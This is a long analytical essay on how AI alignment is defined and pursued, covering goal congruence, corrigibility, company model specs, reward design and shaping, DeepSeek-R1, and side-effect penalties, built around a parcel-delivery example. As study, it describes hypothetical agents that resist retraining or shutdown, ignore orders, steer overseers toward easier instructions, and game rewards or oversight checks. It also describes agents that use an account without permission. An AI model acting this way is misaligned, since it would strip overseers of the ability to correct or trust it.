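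"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" only partly rejects goal congruence. The paper calls an AI misaligned whenever the AI acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, which is a matching standard. It also compares giving a robot the true human utility function to an economist's solution to incomplete contracts, in which the firm is sold to the agent so that she bears all the consequences of her decisions. Norms then bring an agent closer to a match that its designers cannot write down. The paper disagrees with goal congruence when it claims that norms do not reduce to preferences. It argues that norms emerge from the interaction of many people rather than belonging to one person, as preferences do, and that people often prefer an action because they expect others to approve of it.

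A defender of goal congruence can accept the vase example. The principal would mind if the vase broke, so an agent with her ranking would avoid breaking it, and the community's norms are useful evidence of what she minds. The two accounts differ when she does not mind. For instance, her ranking in the first section does not distinguish paying a courier from using the colleague's account, so an agent that matches it has no reason to prefer the courier. An agent that counts the community's condemnation against an action pays the courier, without misunderstanding her. The defender could reply that the agent should match society's ranking instead of hers, but then society, not she, would be the principal.

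### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) attack rankings more directly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" because it takes preferences to represent human values and aims to satisfy them. Two literature reviews support their description of the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* covers 94 papers, most of which leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and report that researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably.

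One objection is that preferences can be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but it may not. A utility function assigns each option a number, so it can only represent her as preferring one option or finding them equally good.

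Rankings also leave out reasons. The principal may rank Friday above Monday because the recipient goes on holiday on Saturday. If the holiday is cancelled, an agent that knows this reason can work out that Monday will now do, but an agent that knows only her ranking of days cannot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a three-stage model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options under each of her values separately, trades the values off where she is willing to, and then chooses. Preferences also change. Aiming at informed preferences deals with changes that come from learning, but other changes come from drift, a deliberate change of life or getting used to bad conditions. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and nothing in the preferences determines which set an agent should match.

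Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. For an assistant that helps someone with many things over a long period, they propose using the ideal of a good assistant as the standard. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what its user wants, helps her with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and lets her values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others for her. They do not offer a definitive list of requirements, since they think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate the standard.

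They add that developers already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, not which answer they would like for themselves. This is a fair description of raters' instructions, although raters may not keep the two judgments separate.

A strength of this approach is that people can agree on norms while disagreeing about outcomes. The two customers who both need the last Friday slot might agree to a first-come, first-served rule, and agents that followed it would no longer be opponents.

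Those who favour goal congruence can answer most of these objections. They can drop the assumption of completeness, as Korinek and Balwit do for society's ranking, and require an agent's ranking to have gaps where its principal's does. They can describe outcomes in more detail, so that "arrives on Monday while the recipient is at home" is a separate item in the ranking. They can also say that whoever sets the standard for assistants thereby ranks the ways an assistant might behave, and that a good assistant matches this ranking. This last answer saves the definition, but "matching a ranking" would no longer exclude anything, because any standard yields a ranking that puts compliance above violation. The ranking would also no longer be the user's, and it would cover the assistant's conduct as well as the results.

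### Accepting correction

People may be unable to tell what an agent's goals are before they rely on it. Some researchers therefore look for an agent that, whatever its final goals, lets people stop, change or retrain it and follows stated rules of conduct. Such an agent is called corrigible.

Agent 2 in the original table shows why an agent will not automatically accept correction. It values Monday at 10 and Friday at 6, so if its designer plans to retrain it to book Fridays, it would lose 4 by its own ranking. It has reason to resist as long as it would lose less than 4 by resisting. Defenders of goal congruence can point out that a well-matched agent has no such motive, and will accept correction because its principal wants to be able to correct it. But this does not protect people from a badly matched agent, the kind they most need to correct.

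An agent whose goals match its principal's may still ignore her orders. Suppose she tells it to cancel a courier, and the agent is 95% sure that she has confused two addresses. If it carries on and is right, the parcel arrives on Friday, which is worth 10 to her. If it is wrong, the parcel is lost, which is worth 0. Cancelling means a Monday delivery, worth 6. Carrying on has an expected value of 9.5 to her, so an agent that maximises her expected utility ignores the order. A corrigible agent cancels and tells her about the address. Carrying on serves her better only if agents this confident are right more than 60% of the time. If they are right only half the time, its expected value is 5, and she is better off with the corrigible agent. The case for corrigibility is therefore strongest while people have little evidence about how far to trust an agent's judgment.

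An agent can also escape correction by influencing the person who would correct it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a reward function R(s, c), where c is the instruction currently in force. The agent adds up its rewards across all instructions, so it prefers instructions that are easier to satisfy. Suppose success is worth 10 under any instruction, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time when told "by Friday" but always succeeds when told "by Monday". Persuading the person to say Monday instead raises its expected reward from 8 to 10. Shutdown is the extreme case, because no further reward follows.

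Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to suggest a remedy. The agent would rank any two histories in which the same instructions apply at the same times, but have no preference between histories in which the instructions or their timing differ. It would work hard at its current instruction but would not reliably tend to prolong or replace it. They say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale. The proposal also reverses the aim of goal congruence, since the designer deliberately builds an agent that does not care which instructions are in force, although the principal does.

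Good conduct is weaker evidence of alignment if an agent can plan around the people who judge it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider treating an agent's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of alignment, because a misaligned agent loses more when it is overruled. They note that a misaligned agent could cheat by asking only when it expects to agree with the humans or to lose little by giving way. A defender of goal congruence can fairly conclude that the agent must be disposed to accept correction when nobody is checking, which is again a claim about its motives.

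Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers both goals and behaviour. Anthropic hopes that Claude will have good values of its own, and it generally prefers cultivating judgment to laying down rules, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. For now, it asks Claude to put an even higher priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight, and it does not want this priority to depend on Claude's other values. Claude may object openly or decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape control. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and could give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing.

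OpenAI's Model Spec concentrates on behaviour. The late 2025 versions rank instructions by source, placing OpenAI's own above developers' and developers' above users'. They allow a model only the goals that follow from the applicable instructions and the Spec itself. A model may not treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves, and it may not appoint itself an enforcer of morality. Anthropic wants its models to have good goals, with correctability as a safeguard, whereas OpenAI wants its models to have no independent goals. A model that ranked outcomes exactly as its user does would fail both standards if it evaded shutdown to bring about the outcome they both prefer. The companies' documents record what they want from their models, and are not evidence that training achieves it.

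### Where the choice of criterion matters

Some disagreements between these criteria are only about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe a use of the word that they call task reliability, in which a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. The agent that unknowingly books a courier on strike is misaligned in this sense but aligned in Christiano's, and the fix is the same under either definition.

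Other agents get different verdicts that affect what a designer should do next:

| Agent | Goal congruence | Intent | Role norms | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the principal's ranking of end states and uses the colleague's account | Aligned | Aligned if she would want this | Misaligned | Aligned if it stops when told |
| Shares her ranking but ignores an order to stop that it thinks is mistaken | Aligned | Depends on whether her order or her informed wish counts | Misaligned | Misaligned |
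| Prefers Monday but books Friday when told and accepts retraining | Misaligned | Aligned if it is sincerely trying | Aligned | Aligned |

A designer who requires goal congruence would keep training the agent in the last row until it preferred Friday. A designer who requires correctability could release that agent as it is, and would put the effort into testing whether it still accepts correction when it could get away with refusing. This second designer would not release the agent in the middle row, even though its ranking is already correct.

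Jha and colleagues find similar conflicts in current research. Besides task reliability, they describe two ideals. A system violates social judiciousness if its use creates or worsens undesirable social trends, and takeover avoidance if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Researchers who worry about misinformation want language models to invent fewer facts. Those who worry about takeover may object that this makes the models more competent, and so potentially better at evading oversight, unless developers also take specific countermeasures. Training a model to write out reasoning that never looks objectionable may likewise please users while teaching it to hide its intentions. Checking for demographic bias is different work from checking whether a system can copy itself, so a legal requirement to audit "alignment" doesn't specify which kind of auditor to hire.

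Jha and colleagues infer from such conflicts that no single ideal could unify the field, because one intervention can advance one ideal and set back another, but this does not follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, and health includes both. A principal who cares about accurate answers and about human control can rank combinations of the two, and an agent could in principle share that ranking. The conflicts do show that someone has to make the trade-off, and that calling both aims "alignment" hides it. Their claim that the dispute is partly factual is more convincing. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give preventing one low priority mostly do so because they find it implausible. Jha and colleagues leave to future experiments another factual question, how often reducing a model's invented facts also makes it better at scheming.

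## The view that a reward function should state results and leave the means to the agent

In reinforcement learning, a designer who wants an agent to rank outcomes as she does conveys her ranking mainly through the reward function. The usual advice is to reward the result she wants and let the agent work out how to reach it. The best-known version of this advice is in the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes the reward signal as a way of communicating to a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

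Their example is a chess program, which should get +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. It should get nothing extra for taking pieces or controlling the centre, even though good players do both, because it might find a way to collect those rewards without winning. If a designer added 0.25 for every captured piece, a loss after twelve captures would score 2, more than the 1.75 for a win after three.

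Sutton and Barto say that a designer's knowledge of chess belongs in the initial policy or the initial value function. The initial policy is the way the agent behaves before training starts, and the value function is its estimate of how much reward it can still expect from each state. A designer who believes in controlling the centre can give the program high initial estimates for positions where it does so. If she is wrong, the program loses games from those positions and the estimates fall. Training would not correct a reward for controlling the centre in this way, because the reward is what training uses to measure success.

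Even a reward for results alone can go wrong. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and finds that it does not get any better at escaping. Every route out of the maze earns 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A reward of −1 for each step inside the maze would give shorter routes a higher total. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions, applied them to earlier research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of it.

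### The reward hypothesis

Sutton and Barto's approach rests on the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. This assumes more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, discussed in the first section, which gives each outcome one number. The reward hypothesis also requires that the value of a whole history can be split into amounts for the individual steps. Sutton and Barto defend it by pointing to how many tasks fit the format, although some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function of the form R(s, a, s′). The hypothesis does not favour results over means, since the number at each step could depend on either.

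*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises its food needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried and some social intelligence to stop other squirrels stealing them. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, handle them, and encourage young children to make less mess. No one has to reward these abilities separately, because each helps achieve the agent's single goal.

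A reward for cleanliness might well lead the kitchen robot to develop social intelligence, but the reward is the same whether the robot encourages the children or frightens them out of the kitchen. Reward may be enough to produce an ability without determining how the agent will use it.

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay in reply, objects that the hypothesis is ambiguous. If it means that evolution does the maximising over many generations, it is trivially true that this can produce intelligence, since humans exist. If it means that an animal learns everything during its life from one reward signal, the essay argues that it is mostly false. A young bird learning to sing should get more reward the better its song sounds. But the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise instead of looking for food, so practice should be more rewarding when the song sounds bad. One signal cannot easily do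 both jobs. The essay's solution, which it says also evolved in nature, is to send different signals to the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that decides how to spend time. Both signals still depend on how good the song is, so the objection is to using a single reward for everything, not to rewarding results.

### Advice, limits and predictions

People can mean three different things when they say that rewards are about "what, not how":

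- Advice: designers should reward results and put their knowledge of the means somewhere else.
- A limit: a reward function can only describe results.
- A prediction: a trained agent will pursue whatever its reward function scores.

A reward function can reward means as well as results, and the advice to state only results does not depend on this being impossible. The function is written R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, so two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state can have different rewards. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot that collects empty cans can search for them or wait for someone to bring one. Even if its battery is fully charged before and after, searching has a higher reward than waiting because the robot finds more cans that way. The difference comes from a result, the number of cans, which the state description leaves out. But the same notation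 would let a designer penalise searching because it annoys people in the office. Sutton and Barto themselves suggest penalising the robot for collisions and for making people shout at it, just before their remark about "what, not how".

The parcel agent's designer can do the same. In the first section, a Friday delivery had a return of 9 through the colleague's account and 8.1 by courier, because the courier took a step longer. If the designer subtracts 2 for using the account, that route has a return of 7 and the agent does better to pay the courier. She can therefore reward or penalize the means, so any argument for leaving them out must depend on what happens when designers include them.

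Sutton and Barto also make this prediction in their textbook, writing that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward." This is a fair description of what the training algorithm pushes towards, but it is too strong a claim about the finished agent. The agent that followed its partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order is a counterexample. Sutton and Barto themselves describe designers who adjust a reward signal and try again because the agent failed to learn, learned too slowly or learned the wrong thing.

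They also describe automated searches for good reward functions, in which researchers train an agent on each candidate and score its behaviour against the designer's true goal. The best reward was not always the true goal, which complicates the idea of matching goals. An agent with little computing power, information or time to learn can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one. Sutton and Barto compare this to taste. Animals cannot detect the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain flavours, which usually leads them to a reasonable diet but can mislead them when their surroundings change.

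A defender of goal congruence can accept this finding, because an agent whose goals match its designer's is not always the most useful one, as the clumsy agent in the second section showed. Still, given this finding, a designer with a limited agent may have good reasons to reward something other than the result she cares about.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Designers are tempted to reward intermediate steps because rewards for the final result are often too rare to learn from. An agent that starts with random moves may never beat a good opponent at chess, and so may never receive the reward for winning. Extra rewards along the way let it start learning sooner, but it may pursue them for their own sake.

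Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. The target was a kilometre from the start, much too far for the agent to reach by accident while it was still learning to balance. In their first experiments they therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

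The agent circled because circling scored well under its reward function. The designers should have rewarded reaching the goal, but they rewarded getting closer to it. They were right that an agent reaches a goal by getting closer, but the agent could earn this reward without ever arriving.

A designer's beliefs about the means can also be false, or become false later. In his lecture slides, Brad Knox describes a grid in which an agent gets 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move, so it does best by going straight to the goal. He asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead there. The reward function would still favour the moves the designer chose, because the rewards don't depend on whether the agent reaches the goal.

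### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Despite the bicycle example, designers need not avoid all rewards for intermediate steps. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that potential shaping, mentioned briefly in the first section, adds rewards for progress without changing which policy is best.

The potential Φ(s) says how promising the designer thinks state s is, and each move from s to s′ adds this to the reward:

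F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. To see the effect on the return, take a history that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra rewards, discounted like any others, add up to:

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contains γ·Φ(s₁) and the next one, after multiplication by γ, contains −γ·Φ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way. Such a sum is said to telescope, and all that remains is:

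γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If the history ends at s₃ and the designer gives every end state a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. A longer history works the same way. If it never ends, the leftover term at the far end shrinks to nothing, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The new return of any history is therefore the old return minus Φ(s₀):

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts from s₀ loses this same amount, so the best policy remains the best and every other policy falls short of it by as much as before.

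The condition on end states is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer gives the outcome "arrives Monday" a potential of 8 and "arrives Friday" a potential of 0, and training stops when the parcel arrives. After two steps the leftover term is 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, which raises the return for Monday from 5.4 to 11.88, above the 9 for Friday. The term now changes which delivery is best instead of only giving a hint about how to make it.

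For a small example with three states, suppose the parcel is at the office, at the depot or delivered. From the office the agent can send it to the depot. From the depot it can either send the parcel on to the recipient or call it back to the office. Delivery has a reward of 10, everything else has a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The designer compares two ways of encouraging progress. One is a plain bonus of 3 each time the parcel goes to the depot. The other is a potential of 4 for the office, 8 for the depot and 0 for delivered, which produces these additions:

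- office to depot: 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2
- depot to office: 0.9 × 4 − 8 = −4.4
- depot to delivered: 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8

The table gives the returns for three things the agent might do.

| What the agent does | Original reward | With the plain bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the parcel straight through | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| Calls it back once, then delivers it | 7.29 | 12.72 | 3.29 |
| Sends it back and forth forever | 0 | 15.79 | −4 |

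The plain bonus reverses the order. As with the bicycle, the agent does best by repeatedly making progress without ever arriving. Adding the potential-based reward lowers every return by 4, the potential of the office, so the order stays the same. It also gives the agent useful feedback sooner. Under the original reward, the agent learns nothing from its first move, but with the potential-based reward it immediately gets 3.2 for sending the parcel to the depot and loses 4.4 if it calls the parcel back.

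Klassen points out that the best potential for a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from there, which in the example is 9 for the office and 10 for the depot. Each correct move then has a total reward of 0, while calling the parcel back has a reward of −1.9, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. This is nearly the same as the grid in Knox's slides, where good moves earn 0 and bad moves earn less, except that the potential is added to a real reward for delivery. If the designer is badly wrong and gives the depot a potential of −10 and the office 0, the agent loses 9 on its first move but gets 20 for the delivery, or 18 after discounting. The return for sending the parcel straight through is therefore still 9.

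Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, potential shaping is the only change that can't make a worse policy look best, whatever the agent turns out to be able to do. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to make other changes safely. For example, a plain bonus for going to the depot would be harmless if the agent could never call the parcel back.

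Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) connected this result to Sutton and Barto's advice. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by each state's potential. If the first agent's estimates all start at 0, it receives 3.2 more than its estimate when it sends the parcel to the depot. The second agent starts with estimates of 4 for the office and 8 for the depot. It receives no reward for the move, but its new position is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is also 3.2 more than its estimate of 4. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, the two agents always change their estimates by the same amount, and that they also behave identically under almost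 all the usual ways of choosing actions.

A potential is therefore another form of initial value function, which is where Sutton and Barto say knowledge about means should go. For problems with a limited number of separate states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates and leaving the reward alone. He also warns that a harmless potential may not be helpful. If the initial estimates are too low, the time some agents take to first reach the goal grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

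Potential shaping does not help a designer who has a preference about the means and not just a belief about them. Suppose she gives the state "logged in to the colleague's account" a potential of −5 and all other states 0. The agent loses 4.5 when it logs in and, after discounting, gets the same amount back a step later, so the best policy stays the same. To keep the agent out of the account, she needs a penalty that it does not get back, like the 2 points above, which deliberately changes the best policy. Potential shaping cannot forbid a way of reaching the goal because it leaves the best policy unchanged, which is also how it protects the goal from bad advice about the means.

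### Evidence from trained systems

Rewarding results is good advice only if agents can find effective means that nobody taught them. Early evidence that they can came from board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with rewards only for winning and losing and no human games to imitate, and became stronger than the earlier version that had beaten a world champion. But Go is unusually well suited to this approach because its rules define both the result and every legal way of reaching it. As Sutton and Barto note, the program could plan ahead because it knew those rules.

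Language models have since provided evidence from less tidy tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might stop the model from finding better ones.

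DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or ran the model's code on a set of tests for a programming problem. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers, but nothing in the reward depended on the content of that reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the answers, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

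For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the reward counts only accuracy and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones, including whatever reasoning led to them.

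During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also became much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered a step. DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these habits directly.

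This is good evidence that a reward for results can produce sophisticated means, but it does not show that the model invented them from nothing. DeepSeek-AI say that the model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this allowed the model to produce plausible attempts, so that reinforcement learning could select the good ones. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the knowledge about means was in the initial policy.

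DeepSeek also disliked some of the means that R1-Zero found. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. Its tests showed that this made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but the company accepted the loss to get reasoning that people preferred.

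The final DeepSeek-R1 also learned from examples of readable reasoning and from rewards for being helpful and harmless. It scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, and did slightly better on the American competition, at 79.8%. But on a Chinese mathematics competition, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the final model 78.8%. DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so one cannot say how much of this difference came from telling the model how to reason.

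Rewards that a program can check have since become common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives them as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and Kimi k1.5. They have the same weakness as a reward for riding a bicycle to a distant goal. As *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, if all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing.

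A more recent experiment is less favourable to this view. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial tasks in which a model has to work out why another model's training failed. A program marks the answers and can give partial credit. In a pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning barely changed the untrained model's score, from 0.311 to 0.314. Training on 1,200 correct examples instead raised it to 0.785. Reinforcement learning after the examples added only modest gains, on tasks that differed from the training tasks. They found that the remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, which left the algorithm little to compare.

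The trial ran for only fifteen steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400, and the tasks were narrow, so it does not refute the earlier result. It does suggest that showing an agent how to do something can take much less training than letting it find out for itself, at least when good examples are available. That is compatible with Sutton and Barto's advice, since examples change the initial policy without changing the reward.

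The evidence is weakest for tasks whose results are hard to check. DeepSeek says that a reliable reward for writing is difficult to build, and that a model may find ways to exploit an unreliable one. Mathematics and Go are also tasks in which the means hardly matter to anyone else. If a model tries ten bad approaches before it finds a proof, the proof is just as good and nobody is worse off. But a parcel agent that tries out its colleagues' accounts may still deliver on Friday every time, and so get full marks on a test that records only when parcels arrive.

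## The view that the means must be specified or judged as well

If the parcel agent is rewarded only for outcomes, it has no reason to pay a courier rather than use a colleague's account without permission, and discounting can even favour using the account. Some researchers conclude that designers must also specify the means or have someone judge them. Firms have dealt with the same problem for much longer than AI designers have.

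### Controlling results, actions and people

Kenneth Merchant, the accounting scholar who wrote *The Control Function of Management*, distinguishes three forms of control. Managers can control results by measuring what people achieve. They can control actions by deciding what people may do and checking that they comply. Or they can control personnel by choosing and training people who will do the right thing unsupervised.

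Controlling results works well when managers can measure the results that matter, and controlling actions works well when they know which actions are desirable. When both are difficult, Merchant recommends personnel control. In his article he warned that the usual advice to measure and give feedback "can be seriously misleading", because measurement is often infeasible and, even when feasible, is often inferior to other controls.

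The parcel agent's designer can measure the day of delivery and the cost, so it makes sense to control those results. Neither measurement shows whether the agent had permission to use an account, but she already knows that it should not use one without permission, so she can control that action directly. If she instead asked an agent for a promising new theory in physics, she might not know what a good result looks like or which steps lead to one. She would then depend on the agent's character, as a firm does with a senior researcher. Firms can look at a candidate's record in similar jobs, whereas a new AI system may have none.

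In Merchant's account, a firm can control actions by making some of them impossible, reviewing plans before people carry them out, or holding people accountable for what they did. AI researchers have proposed similar methods for specifying or judging the means an AI system uses.

### Penalties for side effects

The designer could penalize the agent for using the account, but she would also have to think of every other bad method. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on disturbing the world, which would cover harms that nobody listed.

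Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two examples. An agent that crosses a room should walk around a vase, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward at each step:

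reward − β·d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state with which the agent's effects are compared, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Suppose breaking either the vase or the eggs gives a d of 0.5 and β is 10, so the penalty for either is 5 points. The agent then goes around the vase if walking through it saves time worth only 1 point, but breaks the eggs if the omelette is worth 50.

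Choosing the baseline is hard. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, some agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt. Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Some agents with this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline state.

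Their solution, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at just its last step. This penalizes the agent once for each change, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only later, so the comparison also has to include how both situations would develop.

The measure d needs similar care. If it only records whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability:

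d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

R(y; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state y to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if it can never reach x. The penalty therefore grows with the number of states that the agent has put out of reach. Combined with stepwise inaction, the penalty avoided all of these problems in the simulations, but it requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger environments.

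Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, chosen at random, and penalised it for changing how well it could pursue them. The method is called attainable utility preservation:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ is the return the agent could still get from auxiliary reward i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Random goals can help because many goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals the designer forgot to mention. In one test, five random reward functions were enough.

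The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Otherwise an agent that expected someone to switch it off could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on improves its prospects for every goal. But the simplest version failed a test of this kind, in which the agent had two steps to disable its off switch. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although the agent would have lost 250 if it had been switched off. Comparing what happens over several further steps of inaction reveals the larger difference.

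*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earned points for building or removing patterns of cells, and the researchers counted damage to green patterns that the reward ignored. With the penalty, the agent did 28% as much damage as the same learning algorithm without it in the easiest building task, 63% as much in a building task with more green cells, and about 75% as much in a removal task. In a task with random changes, it did 39% as much damage and earned slightly more reward. When the researchers made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

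These penalties measure how much an action disturbs the environment, not whether the agent had permission to take it. Suppose the colleague's account has a flat monthly rate. Using it puts no states out of reach, but paying a courier spends money the agent cannot get back, which puts two of ten possible states out of reach. With a β of 10, a Friday delivery by courier drops from 10 points to 8 while one through the account stays at 10, so the penalty favors the borrowed account.

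The penalties also depend on what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Limits on expected cost

An agent that is penalized for using bad means will still use them when the result is valuable enough. The 2-point penalty in the previous section kept the agent out of the colleague's account for an ordinary parcel. If an urgent parcel is worth 100 points instead of 10, the courier has a return of 81 and the account has a return of 88 after the penalty, so the agent uses the account.

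The alternative is to set a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it, the designer writes one or more cost functions C(s, a, s′) in addition to the reward function. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is within the limit:

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, discounted in the same way as rewards, and d is now the limit. If each unauthorised use of an account costs 1 and the limit is 0, a policy that meets the limit never uses an account without authorisation, however urgent the parcel. Whether a large enough penalty could always have the same effect is a separate mathematical question.

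A limit above 0 doesn't work like an ordinary rule. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.05 lets the agent use the account for one parcel in twenty, and the agent does best by choosing the parcels where the account helps most. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. A policy that does 0.05 units of harm every time has the same expected harm as one that does 5 units in one case out of a hundred.

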